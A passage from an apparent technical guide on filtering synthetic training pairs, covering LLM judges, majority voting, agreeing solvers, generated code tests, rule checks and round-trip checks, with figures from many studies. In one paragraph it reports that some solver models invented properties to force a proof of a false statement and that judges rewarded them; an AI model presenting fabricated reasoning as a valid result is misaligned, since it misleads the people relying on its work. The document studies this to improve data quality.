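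Judges had to call each question correct or incorrect, so guessing would score 50%. The strongest models mostly scored 72% to 76%. They date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and include GPT-4o, o1, o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels, which count irrelevant detail as faulty expression. An example in one prompt asks how far a car travels in two hours at 60 km/h, and also mentions its colour and licence plate. That question has a clear answer, so a judge that accepted one like it would be marked wrong without letting a mismatched pair through.

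Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict. The table gives both rates for the harder half of the benchmark, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Judge | Flawed questions caught | Sound questions passed | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 84% | 59% | 88% |
| o1 | 69% | 83% | 78% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 87% | 67% | 78% |
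| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 81% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | 94% | 49% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 50% | 88% | 49% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | – | – | 69% | 78% |

If 30% of a dataset's questions were flawed, filtering them with o1 would leave about 14% flawed, close to the 12.5% in the example above. Filtering with Qwen2.5-72B would leave 17% flawed but discard only 6% of the sound questions.

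One of o1's failures shows how a judge can miss a contradiction. The question said that an angle was either 30° or 45°, although its other conditions allowed only one value. The model treated both values as possible and checked only whether each step was consistent with the one before.

The results on answers are weaker than they look. On the easier half, a judge that marked every answer correct would have scored 79.6%, more than o1 (76.6%) or o3 (72.0%). *MathDebugger* also reports an average F1 of only 43% for finding wrong answers, from repeated runs of three models on smaller samples.

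The process reward model in the table has a tenth of Qwen2.5-72B's parameters, yet it caught more wrong answers. Another process reward model, Skywork-PRM-7B, caught 89% of the wrong answers but passed only 40% of the correct ones. The test treated each solution as a single step, which isn't how process reward models normally work, so it may understate what they can do.

### Solving a problem and judging it

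*MathDebugger* describes a gap between solving and verifying, in which models tuned for mathematics or long reasoning often judge worse than general ones. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which caught fewer flawed questions and passed fewer sound ones than Qwen2.5-72B. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek-R1, which was mainly stricter than Qwen2.5-72B, though it was also less accurate at naming the type of flaw in the easier half of the questions (70% against 78%). QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored badly partly because the scoring program couldn't read 38.2% of its outputs on that half.

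Telling the models the true error type slightly improved their corrections. For questions with missing conditions, GPT-4o's repair rate rose from 49.2% to 53.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 52.1% to 55.6%. The gains for other types were between 0.5 and 2.1 points. A real pipeline would gain less, because a model would have to identify the type first, and the best judges did this correctly for at most 79% of flawed questions and 64% of wrong answers.

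Judges from 2026 do better, though on different tests. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A filter that was right 87.7% of the time on both good and bad pairs would cut a 30% error rate to about 6% among the pairs it kept.

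But a newer or more capable model isn't always a better judge. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test with solvable engineering problems and flawed versions of them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 flawed versions, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), which covers the forces in structures such as trusses, reports that the best solvers weren't necessarily the most reliable judges of student work. GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of the problems in that benchmark. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports a similar gap between solving and judging in tax calculations, among four models that got 89% to 97% of the unaltered cases right.

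A false premise in the instruction is especially dangerous. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), one task asked for a proof of a false statement in algebra. Some solvers invented properties to force the result, and human graders gave them zero, but nearly every frontier judge gave them at least 0.9 out of 1. On another task, advanced solvers recognized that part of the statement was false and gave a counterexample, and the judges marked them down. One judge wrote that the solver's "mathematical insight is superior to the flawed problem statement" but still deducted points. A filter with this behavior would keep the mismatched pairs and discard replies that point out the error. The rubric should therefore have the judge check whether the instruction is sound before checking whether the response follows it.

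### Getting more out of a judge

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus missed most errors in responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2. Neither sampling several verdicts from the same model nor combining several models improved the results.

Naik and colleagues had more success by varying the prompt. They noticed that small judges often repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, or silently filled a gap with their own argument. One of their prompts uses the second habit by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Their final method makes twelve calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models.

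Tang and colleagues reviewed the mistakes Claude Opus 4.7 made as a judge and wrote four new prompts to prevent them, but none made it as good as the older Opus 4.6. They suggest that the newer model decides how long to think and often stops too soon. They advise switching judges instead of tuning the prompt.

Another option is to train a judge. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach small models to solve valid questions and reject invalid ones. A model earned 1 point for a correct answer or a justified rejection, and lost points for rejecting a valid question. Without that penalty, rejecting a hard question would never have scored lower than answering it wrongly. The trained model then assessed each new question nine times, and questions it judged invalid more than half the time were discarded. The training labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the small judge may have learned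 to miss the same flaws.

### What the student's own probabilities reveal

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the average token probability on Donkii, their collection of pairs with known errors. They compared it with three other scores: the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), the probability of the least likely token, and the margin between each target token and the highest-scoring other token. They fine-tuned T5 models of four sizes on the data and ranked the pairs from most to least suspect.

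They measured success by average precision. To compute it, one goes down the ranking, records at each real error the share of pairs so far that are errors, and averages those shares. A random ranking scores about the share of errors in the test set.

The test with planted errors used twenty tasks from a human-made collection. In five tasks the responses were emptied, in five half of the responses were swapped, in five half were replaced with a weak model's output, and in the last five half of the prompts were cut short. Average token probability scored 84.3% at detecting these errors, compared with 50.0% by chance. It worked better on faulty responses (89.4%) than on shortened prompts (68.0%).

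Natural errors were much harder to find than planted ones. The best results were 55.4% for Alpaca (45.1% by chance) and 48.1% for mistakes that reviewers had corrected in Super-Natural Instructions (34.9% by chance). The planted errors were easier to find partly because they were crude, such as empty responses, which a single line of code can detect.

The Alpaca result looks different when the errors are split by type:

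| Type of error in Alpaca | Number | Average precision | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | 13 | 62.6% | 37.0% |
| Underspecified input | 13 | 72.2% | 48.0% |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | 14 | 55.7% | 29.8% |
| Needs images, tables or web access | 29 | 61.5% | 50.9% |
| Noise | 77 | 49.8% | 48.4% |

The score could hardly detect noise, which often leaves the response acceptable, so the overall figure understates how well the method finds real mismatches. But some types had only 13 or 14 examples, so their gains are rough estimates.

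The method's formula gives it two weaknesses. First, one wrong digit barely changes the average over a long response. If the digit's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.05 in a 40-token response, the average drops by only 0.02. Second, a mistake repeated throughout the data gets a high probability, so the most harmful errors can look the most normal.

The method takes little compute. The smallest T5 model did best on the planted errors and on Alpaca, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend starting with the second smallest. Averaging over all epochs instead of using only the last one added 1.2 to 3.9 points. For Super-Natural Instructions, scoring whole tasks by the median perplexity of their pairs gave an average precision of 69.3%. A developer could score prompt templates or source files the same way to find those that produce many bad pairs.

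### Length, fluency and family

Researchers have known since 2023 that judge models tend to favour long answers. Comparing response lengths before and after filtering is a simple way to check for this bias. If the filter mostly removes short responses, a person should read a sample of them, because a short response can be complete, as "10:26" is for the ferry question.

Judges also favour text from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge each other's answers to 194 prompts. Since a strong family's answers would win support from any judge, they compared different judges' support for the same answers. Judges from the family that wrote the answers gave them 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Controlling for answer length or for human verdicts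 hardly changed the effect.

Much of the family preference seems to come from familiarity. Judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave text from other families, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. A judge used as a filter is therefore most likely to accept a wrong answer when it is fluent and written in a familiar style. Awuni and colleagues also found that 55.4% of the verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Scoring one pair at a time avoids this order effect, but not necessarily the family preference.

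The same preference can distort the choice of judge. In a test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote and verified the conversations and ranked second among the judges, while Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the other 19 judges hardly moved. This is another reason to choose a judge from a different model family than the response writer.

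Judge models grade human writing less accurately than model writing. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on high-school math solutions written by students and by models. (This is not the Mao team that tested random rewards.) Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by two points or more on 12.8% of the model-written solutions and 28.7% of the students'. A second human grader checked 50 student solutions and never differed from the expert by that much. In most of its large errors on student work, Gemini gave undeserved credit for faulty calculations or was lenient about gaps in the logic. Filters may therefore work less well on pairs whose responses come from web documents than on fully synthetic ones.

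### Hard pairs that a filter throws away

A strict judge can reject many good pairs, especially difficult ones. Naik and colleagues tested a prompt that made judges check proofs step by step. With this prompt, most models caught nearly every flawed proof but also rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. This may be because a step can look wrong until a later part of the proof justifies it.

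The student's probabilities have the same problem, since the student assigns a low probability to a correct solution that uses an unfamiliar method. Some developers select low-probability responses on purpose, as material the student has yet to learn. In one comparison, this did slightly better than selecting pairs by a judge's quality score.

Yet hard items are more likely to be faulty. Tang and colleagues read 120 of their test items and found the ambiguous or wrongly labelled ones concentrated among those judges most often got wrong. Difficulty is some evidence of an error, but not enough to justify deleting a pair. It makes more sense to have people read a sample of the rejected hard pairs and to send the rest to a stronger judge.

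### The settings of one 2026 pipeline

In *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied R-Zero) filtered tens of millions of factual question-answer pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the pairs, starting from Wikipedia material, and both it and Qwen3.5-397B judged them.

Each judge first applies three checks. The answer must not appear in the question, it must be objectively verifiable, and it must not be clearly false. A pair that fails any check is out. The others receive up to 12 points:

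| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Educational value | 0–4 |
| Concrete subject, such as a named person or event | 0–2 |
| Logic of the question | 0–2 |
| Whether the answer follows from the question | 0–2 |
| Relevance and completeness of the supporting facts | 0–2 |

A zero on any criterion excludes the pair. The rest stay if the two judges' scores average at least 8. In a run that produced 2,161,357 new pairs, 834,624 (39%) had a fault in the question, the answer or the supporting material. One machine with eight GPUs could filter 15,700 pairs an hour but write only 2,075.

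The design has some gaps. A pair still passes if a judge marks the answer's correctness as "unknown", which keeps the true but obscure facts this dataset is meant to capture, but also keeps invented ones. A pair can reach 8 points with full marks for educational value and only 1 point on everything else, including whether the answer follows from the question. Averaging also lets a score of 11 outweigh a score of 5, even though the rubric describes a pair scoring 5 as having "significant issues". Making correctness a separate requirement that both judges must confirm would be a safer way to catch mismatches.

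The choice of judges is also debatable. DeepSeek V3.2 assesses its own pairs using nearly the same checks that its writing prompt contained. In the grading test by Mao and colleagues, it was the weakest of the four judges, off by two points or more on 43.4% of the model-written solutions.

Other projects filter much more strictly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a monthly set of test questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro writes from the abstracts of mathematics papers. About 30 of roughly 200 candidates pass automatic filtering and human review. Such strict filtering suits a test, where one bad question noticeably affects the scores, but it would be an expensive way to make a million training pairs.

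No cutoff is right for every dataset, so the developer needs a few hundred labelled pairs to choose one. Suppose a cutoff of 8 removes 60% of the bad pairs in that sample and keeps 95% of the good ones, while a cutoff of 10 removes 85% and keeps 70%. If 30% of the dataset's pairs are bad, the lower cutoff keeps 79% of the dataset, and 15% of the kept pairs are bad. The higher cutoff keeps 54%, of which 8% are bad.

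## Checking answers by solving again, running code or reversing the task

A judge model that only reads a pair can miss a mistake when the text is fluent. Other checks solve the question again, run the code or rebuild the question from the answer, then compare the result with the pair. Each of these checks misses certain mismatches, no matter how many times a developer repeats it.

### Voting among several answers

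Self-consistency is the simplest way to check an answer by solving the problem again. A model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a program extracts the final answers and picks the most common one. To use this as a filter, the developer also sets a minimum share of votes. *DS$^2$-Instruct* (2026) describes a chain that drops an instruction if no answer gets enough votes, and otherwise stores the winning answer as the response.

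Most sampled answers to the ferry question should be 10:26, so the filter keeps the pair. If the departure time is missing, the samples may use different times and give 9:46, 8:46 and 12:46. No answer gets many votes, so the filter drops the question. But if every sample uses a 9:00 departure, the vote for 9:46 is unanimous, and the filter keeps a flawed question with a made-up answer. The unanimous vote also makes the pair look like one of the safest in the dataset.

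Voting also fails on sound questions when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer 35% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote over hundreds of samples will almost always pick the most common wrong answer, so it does worse than a single sample.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting makes a right answer less likely, using 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but its chance of a right answer fell on 65.7% of the questions. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama,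 the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Both models were close to guessing on this test, so a capable solver with easier questions should do much better.

More samples don't solve the problem, because they mostly give a more precise measurement of what the model already prefers. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why samples agree when the majority is wrong. For five open models, they could reproduce nearly all of the agreement by assuming that each question has a fixed set of preferred answers and that every sample is an independent draw from it. For GPT-4.1, this explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics.

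Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, when a right majority answer was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the stronger agreement 61% to 85% of the time, where 50% would be chance. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so agreement is least reliable on hard questions, where developers most need it.

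### Comparing the vote with an answer written alongside the question

Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, add a second source of evidence. (This is not the Yu team that trained students on failed solutions.) Their test, which they call answer-consistency, has three steps:

1. Qwen3-4B reads two example questions, writes a new one, solves it step by step and stores the final answer.
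2. The same model sees only the new question and answers it several times.
3. The question stays in the dataset only if the most common answer matches the stored one.

The two answers are meant to draw on different information. When the model solves a problem while writing it, it can use its plan for the problem, which a later solver doesn't have.

They generated 5,000 questions, filtered them in different ways and used each resulting set to train Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. The last column shows the same comparison with 893 questions in every set, so that the amount of data can't explain the differences.

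| Filter | Questions kept | Score | Score with 893 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| Self-consistency (at least half the votes) | 4,034 | 55.1 | 53.1 or 52.7 |
| Reward-model scores | 2,419 | 56.2 | 52.7 or 53.1 |
| Answer-consistency | 2,926 | 57.2 | 54.2 |

The equal-size scores for the second and third filters are swapped between two of the paper's tables, so answer-consistency leads self-consistency by either 1.1 or 1.5 points. Either lead is small, and although each score averages 16 answers per test problem, this doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

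Self-consistency kept at least 1,108 questions that answer-consistency rejected. On each of these, half or more of the later answers agreed with one another but not with the stored answer, a conflict that a vote alone can't reveal. Either the stored answer was wrong or the later attempts shared a mistake. Answer-consistency drops the question in both cases, so it also loses some sound questions that are merely hard.

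The test depends on a careful first answer. When the model wrote the question and answer without any written reasoning, only 646 of the 5,000 questions passed. A developer who sees such a low pass rate should suspect the stored answers before the questions.

Answer-consistency can't detect a mistake that the model makes both when writing a problem and when solving it. If Qwen3-4B leaves the departure time out of a problem but assumes 9:00, it may store 9:46 as the answer, and the later samples may also assume 9:00. Using a different model as the solver would help if that model makes different assumptions.

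Open-ended requests have no final answer to compare, so Yu and colleagues tested only the instruction, before choosing any response. A model wrote several responses, a reward model scored each one, and the lowest score became the instruction's score. A confusing request should produce a terrible response more often than a clear one. They generated 32 instructions from each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, because a single cutoff for the whole dataset changed the mix of topics.

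The filter raised the average win rate of a Llama-3.1-8B student from 53.9% to 54.7%. The gain was larger with human-written instructions (46.8% to 50.7%), which Yu and colleagues attribute to noisier data. The filter will probably keep an impossible request, such as one to summarize a missing article, if every response to it is equally fluent. It also favours whatever the reward model scores highly.

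### When two solvers agree

A second model makes a better check than a second sample only if the two models make different mistakes. Let $r$ be the share of questions that both solvers get right, and $w$ the share on which both give the same wrong answer. If the developer keeps every question on which they agree, the share of wrong answers in the result is

$$\frac{w}{r+w}$$

Suppose each solver is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions, and they might give the same wrong answer on 1%. They agree on 65%, and about 1.5% of the agreed answers are wrong.

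Now suppose the two solvers tend to fail on the same questions. They are both wrong on 12% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 10%. They are both right on 72%, so they agree on 82%, and about 12% of the agreed answers are wrong. Each solver is exactly as accurate as before, but the error rate among the pairs that pass the check is eight times as high. The check also keeps more pairs, so a developer who looks only at coverage would choose the worse combination of solvers.

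Real solvers can be even more alike. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of the test. The companies have announced no connection between the models. A developer following the usual advice to mix companies might well choose this pair, but either model would be nearly useless for checking the other.

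Kim and colleagues also graded models by treating one strong model's answers as correct. Accuracy scores were too high for models weaker than the grader, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and too low for stronger models. A solver weaker than the response writer will therefore reject some of the best answers in a dataset.

Adding more solvers doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When solvers differ this much in ability, the developer should test them on labelled questions and rely on the best one instead of taking a majority vote.

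### Solving again to select hard problems

Developers also solve questions again to measure their difficulty, which can let wrong answers accumulate. In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 3.3 million mathematics problems that had stored answers. Qwen3-8B attempted each problem four times without written reasoning, and the researchers dropped every problem on which any attempt matched the stored answer, leaving 815,300. The stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B then attempted each of these five times with reasoning, and the researchers kept the 459,600 on which at least one attempt matched.

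The first step removes easy problems, but a problem with a wrong stored answer also looks hard, because a correct answer never matches the stored one. If 5% of the stored answers were wrong at the start and the small model never matched them, those problems would make up about 20% of the 815,300 left after this step, and the second step would have to remove them.

Its rule is lenient. If the stored answer is wrong and the stronger model gives that same wrong answer a fifth of the time, the problem passes with a probability of 67% ($1-0.8^5$). Requiring three matches out of five would cut this to 6%. But it would also throw out most hard problems that have a right stored answer and that the model solves only a fifth of the time, because the match rate is the same in both cases.

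Gao and colleagues had already removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which make lucky matches much more common. A solver guessing at random among four options has a 76% chance of matching the stored answer at least once in five attempts. They had also removed questions with missing premises or figures, but a model identified these by reading the questions, so some will have stayed.

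### Running code against tests

Programs allow a more direct check. A script runs the response on a set of inputs and compares each output with the expected one, and the pair stays in the dataset if enough tests pass. Passing a test is strong evidence that the program handles that input correctly, provided that the expected output is right.

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a departure time and a crossing time and returns the arrival time. A test with 9:40 and 46 minutes catches a program that returns 9:86, but catching one that mishandles arrivals after midnight requires a test such as 23:40 and 46 minutes. A test can also be too strict. If it accepts only "10:26", it fails a program that returns "10:26 am", which may be acceptable.

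In many chains a model also writes the tests. For *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed such tests for 300 Python tasks. They judged 21% of the test sets correct and complete, and 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests that junior experts wrote. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.07). The model's tests were the simplest in the study, written from the problem description alone.

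To find out how much the tests matter, Gureja and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic solutions selected in different ways, mixed with a fixed set of other data. They compared three ways of writing tests:

- *Minimal* tests came from the problem description only.
- *Structured* tests came from a model that also saw a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and had to look for edge cases and untested logic.
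- *Contrastive* tests had to make at least one of several candidate solutions fail.

A student trained using structured tests scored about 3 points higher than one trained using minimal tests, and contrastive tests added about 1 more point. The risk with these better tests is that a test writer that reads a faulty solution may copy the mistake into the expected output, and the faulty program will then pass.

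Requiring a solution to pass two tests of the same kind instead of one raised the student's score by about 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. In a separate comparison, a student trained on data with more hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on data with more easy problems.

### What happened when solutions could fail some tests

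Developers usually keep a solution only if it passes every test. Suppose a set has five tests and each has an independent 10% chance of a wrong expected output. A correct program then passes all five only 59% of the time, but it passes at least four 92% of the time. Accepting four out of five keeps many more correct programs, but it also accepts the ferry program that breaks after midnight if only one of the five tests covers that case.

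Which effect is larger depends on the tests. With the amount of training data held constant, the student did best in most of the programming languages Gureja and colleagues tried when solutions had to pass 60% to 80% of the tests. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% gained about 1 point with structured tests but lost half a point with minimal ones, which let through too many wrong programs at the lower threshold.

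Correctness still matters. Gureja and colleagues also took 41,000 problems with two solutions each, where the better solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the worse ones passed 5%. The student trained on the better solutions scored 3 points higher. All these results measure student performance, not how many of the kept programs are wrong, so a lower threshold can improve the student while raising the dataset's error rate.

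Using several models to write the tests raised the student's score by 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, but lowered it by 1 point in Python and very slightly in JavaScript.

Even good tests can't show whether a program has interpreted an ambiguous task correctly. If the task is "sort the names", with no order specified, and both the program and the tests sort by surname, every test passes whether or not that was the intended order. This is most likely when one model writes both the program and the tests. Taking the expected outputs from a vote among solutions, as Wu and colleagues did, won't help if most of the solutions share the same misreading.

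### An agent pipeline that kept 912 of 1,200 tasks

Tasks for agents have more parts that can fail. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated tasks in which an agent must train a small machine-learning model and submit its predictions. For each task, language models planned a scenario, then wrote a script that created the data and hidden answers, a second script to score submissions, and finally the description that the agent reads.

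The process started with 1,200 tasks. The data script ran without an error within five attempts for 1,119 of them, and the scoring script did so within three attempts for 1,106 of those. The last check looked at each task's score thresholds, which are like bronze, silver and gold medals and come from baseline methods of increasing strength. A task passed only if every threshold was harder to reach than the one below it and a dummy submission scored worse than the top threshold. This removed 194 tasks, more than twice as many as the other two checks together, and left 912.

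Most of the faulty tasks that the pipeline caught had scripts that ran. A script that runs can still compute the wrong thing, and repeated attempts only make it more likely to run. The threshold check also doesn't test whether the description matches the data. In one task, the agent has to classify road damage in blurred images, and the data script deliberately labels some slightly damaged roads as intact. Someone who read only the description couldn't know whether such a label was intended.

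Zhou and colleagues also had four models attempt 64 of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 92.9% of its comparisons with the others, and GPT-4o-mini won 25.5%. These results suggest that the tasks as a whole measure real ability, but the models would rank much the same even if a minority of the tasks were broken.

### Checking stated constraints with a program

The threshold check is a rule check, which needs no model once someone has written the rule. In instruction data, the most useful rules test constraints that the instruction states. Suppose the ferry question ends, "Answer in one sentence of at most ten words, and give the time in 24-hour format." A program can count the sentences and words and search for a time in the right format. It returns the same result every time and can process millions of pairs with little compute.

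Checking with code works best when the chain stores each constraint as data, for example a type ("maximum words") and a value (10), and generates both the wording and the test from that record. If one model writes the wording freely and another infers the test from it, "at least ten words" can get a test for "at most ten". Stored constraints also make contradictions, such as a minimum length above the maximum, easy to find before a model writes the response.

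Rules that count words or sentences need careful definitions, because programs can differ on whether "24-hour" is one word or two, or whether the full stop in "Dr. Lee" ends a sentence. Testing each rule on a few responses written to pass and a few written to fail will expose most of these problems. A response that misses a limit by one word is worth rechecking, since the program may count words differently from a reader.

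Rule checks ignore meaning, which is their main weakness. "The ferry arrives at 10:36" satisfies all three constraints and is wrong. An answer to another ferry question would also pass if a script had attached it to this one. Constraints on tone or difficulty can't be checked by counting, so they still need a judge. Rule checks therefore supplement content checks, but it makes sense to run them first because they take little compute.

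### Rebuilding one side of the pair

Reversal checks, often called round-trip checks, work backwards from part of a pair and compare the result with the original. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) introduced them to question-answering data, using an idea from machine translation.

1. A model picks a possible answer from the passage, "1903".
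2. A second model writes a question for it, "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. A third model reads the passage and the question and finds the answer itself.
4. If the two answers match, the example stays.

Two sets of models each generated 8 million examples, and the check kept 2.4 million from one set and 3.2 million from the other. Student models trained on checked examples did better than those trained on the same number of unchecked ones.

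Most of the kept examples were still wrong. When the researchers read some of them, 39% of 46 kept examples were correct, compared with 16% of 44 discarded ones. Combined with the shares of examples that the check kept, these figures imply that about a quarter of all the examples were correct before filtering, and that the check discarded roughly 40% to 50% of the correct ones. These are rough estimates because the samples are small, but they show that a check can improve the training data while leaving many errors in it. Question-writing models have improved a lot since 2019, so the error rate should be far lower today.

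Two 2020 papers used the same method with different models. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* used GPT-2 to write the questions. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* recommends that the checking model be different from the student, and preferably stronger. The paper also applied the check to unanswerable questions, made by pairing a question with another paragraph from the same document. This is a sensible precaution, since the other paragraph may contain the answer.

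Newer versions work in reverse, reconstructing the question from the solution. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), a model writes up to eight solutions to a question. It then infers the question from each solution alone and judges whether the inferred question matches the original. Solutions that pass go through two more checks, one for facts and logic and one for correctness. Each check runs five times, and the solution must pass every time.

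Rebuilding the question from the response can expose a fault that voting misses. Suppose the ferry question lacks a departure time and the response begins, "Leaving at 9:00, the ferry arrives at 9:46." The rebuilt question will probably include the 9:00 departure, and a careful comparison with the original would catch the difference. The check doesn't work if the response only says "9:46", because the model has nothing to rebuild from. It also misses an addition error in a response that restates the question faithfully, because the rebuilt question still matches the original. These limits are presumably why Lee and Liang follow this step with two others.

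Training Qwen3-4B on the solutions that passed all three checks raised its average score on two mathematics contests by 8.4 points. The gain was 4.9 points when the solutions were filtered with a single prompt that asked whether the solution was correct, also run five times. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from rebuilding the question, because the full procedure also makes 20 calls per solution instead of 5 and gives each solution more chances to fail. Part of the gain may come from this stricter filtering.

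Lee and Liang found that when there were few solutions per question, strict filtering through repeated checks could leave too little data. In programming, though, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse than it had been at the start. The same model wrote and checked everything, which Lee and Liang warn can reinforce its systematic mistakes.

A program can also compare the two versions without a judge. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with text in which each item is either a question or an answer, and has one model write the missing side. A second model then rebuilds the original side from the new one. The program turns the original and rebuilt text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures the distance between them. It groups similar items into 200 clusters and drops the 5% of each cluster with the largest distances. Filtering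 within each cluster avoids removing a whole subject just because that subject is hard to rebuild.

This filter raised a Llama-3.1-8B student's average from 53.2 to 54.2 on data based on Alpaca instructions with GPT-4 answers. On data based on the human-written Dolly set, the average stayed at about 51. The effects may be small partly because the filter drops a fixed 5% of the pairs. If 20% of the pairs are mismatched, it removes at most a quarter of them, and if only 1% are mismatched, most of the pairs it drops were fine.

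Embedding distance is also a poor measure of correctness for many tasks. "10:26" and "10:36" have very similar embeddings, although only one is right. Two good poems about the sea can have very different embeddings, so rebuilding a poem from the request "write a poem about the sea" can make a good pair look mismatched. The method of Shen and colleagues is better suited to finding responses on the wrong subject.

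## Choosing whether to discard, repair or keep doubtful pairs

Every check leaves some doubtful pairs, which include both real mismatches and sound pairs that are just hard or unusual. Discarding them makes the dataset more accurate but smaller, and often removes the hardest material first. Keeping them preserves coverage but lets the errors through. Repairing them can work better than either, but it takes more work.

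A simple rule helps to compare the options. Let a sound pair be worth 1 to the student and a mismatched pair be worth $v$, which is negative if the pair does harm. If a share $e_d$ of the doubtful pairs is mismatched, the average doubtful pair is worth

$$(1-e_d) + e_d\,v$$

and keeping the pile pays if this is above zero. When half of it is mismatched, a developer should keep it unless one mismatched pair undoes more than one sound pair. The rule changes for a developer who has plenty of data but can train on only a fixed number of pairs. A doubtful pair then takes the place of a checked one, so it has to be worth as much as that pair. (Both versions ignore diminishing returns, although the thousandth pair on a topic teaches less than the tenth.)

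### 150,000 problems and six filters

*FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off between correctness and coverage in mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 150,000 problems by suggesting ways to make existing problems harder and then applying them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved each problem three times. Six filters then determined which problems to keep and which solution to attach. The solvability filters used the solving model to check whether a problem could be solved, and one of them used a reward model to choose the solution.

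The student, DeepSeek-Math-7B, trained on each filtered dataset, and again on 45,000 pairs from each. The scores are averages over GSM8K and MATH.

| Filter | Problems kept | Score | Score with 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers match | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Judged solvable, solution with the highest reward score | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Judged solvable, first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
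| At least two answers match | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| None, first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| None, majority answer where there is one, otherwise first solution | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

Larger datasets did better, no matter how little they had been checked. At equal size, the results for the six filters were within 0.7 points of one another, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

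Seegmiller and colleagues' counts let us estimate the minimum number of wrong solutions, which they didn't measure directly. For 60,000 problems, no two of the three answers matched. At most one of three different answers can be right, and the first is no more likely to be right than the others, so at least two-thirds of these first solutions should be wrong. The true minimum is a little lower if some answers were equal but written differently. Adding these pairs still raised the score from 72.0 to 73.7. By the rule above, $v$ must be higher than −0.5 here and may well be positive, since a failed solution usually contains many correct steps.

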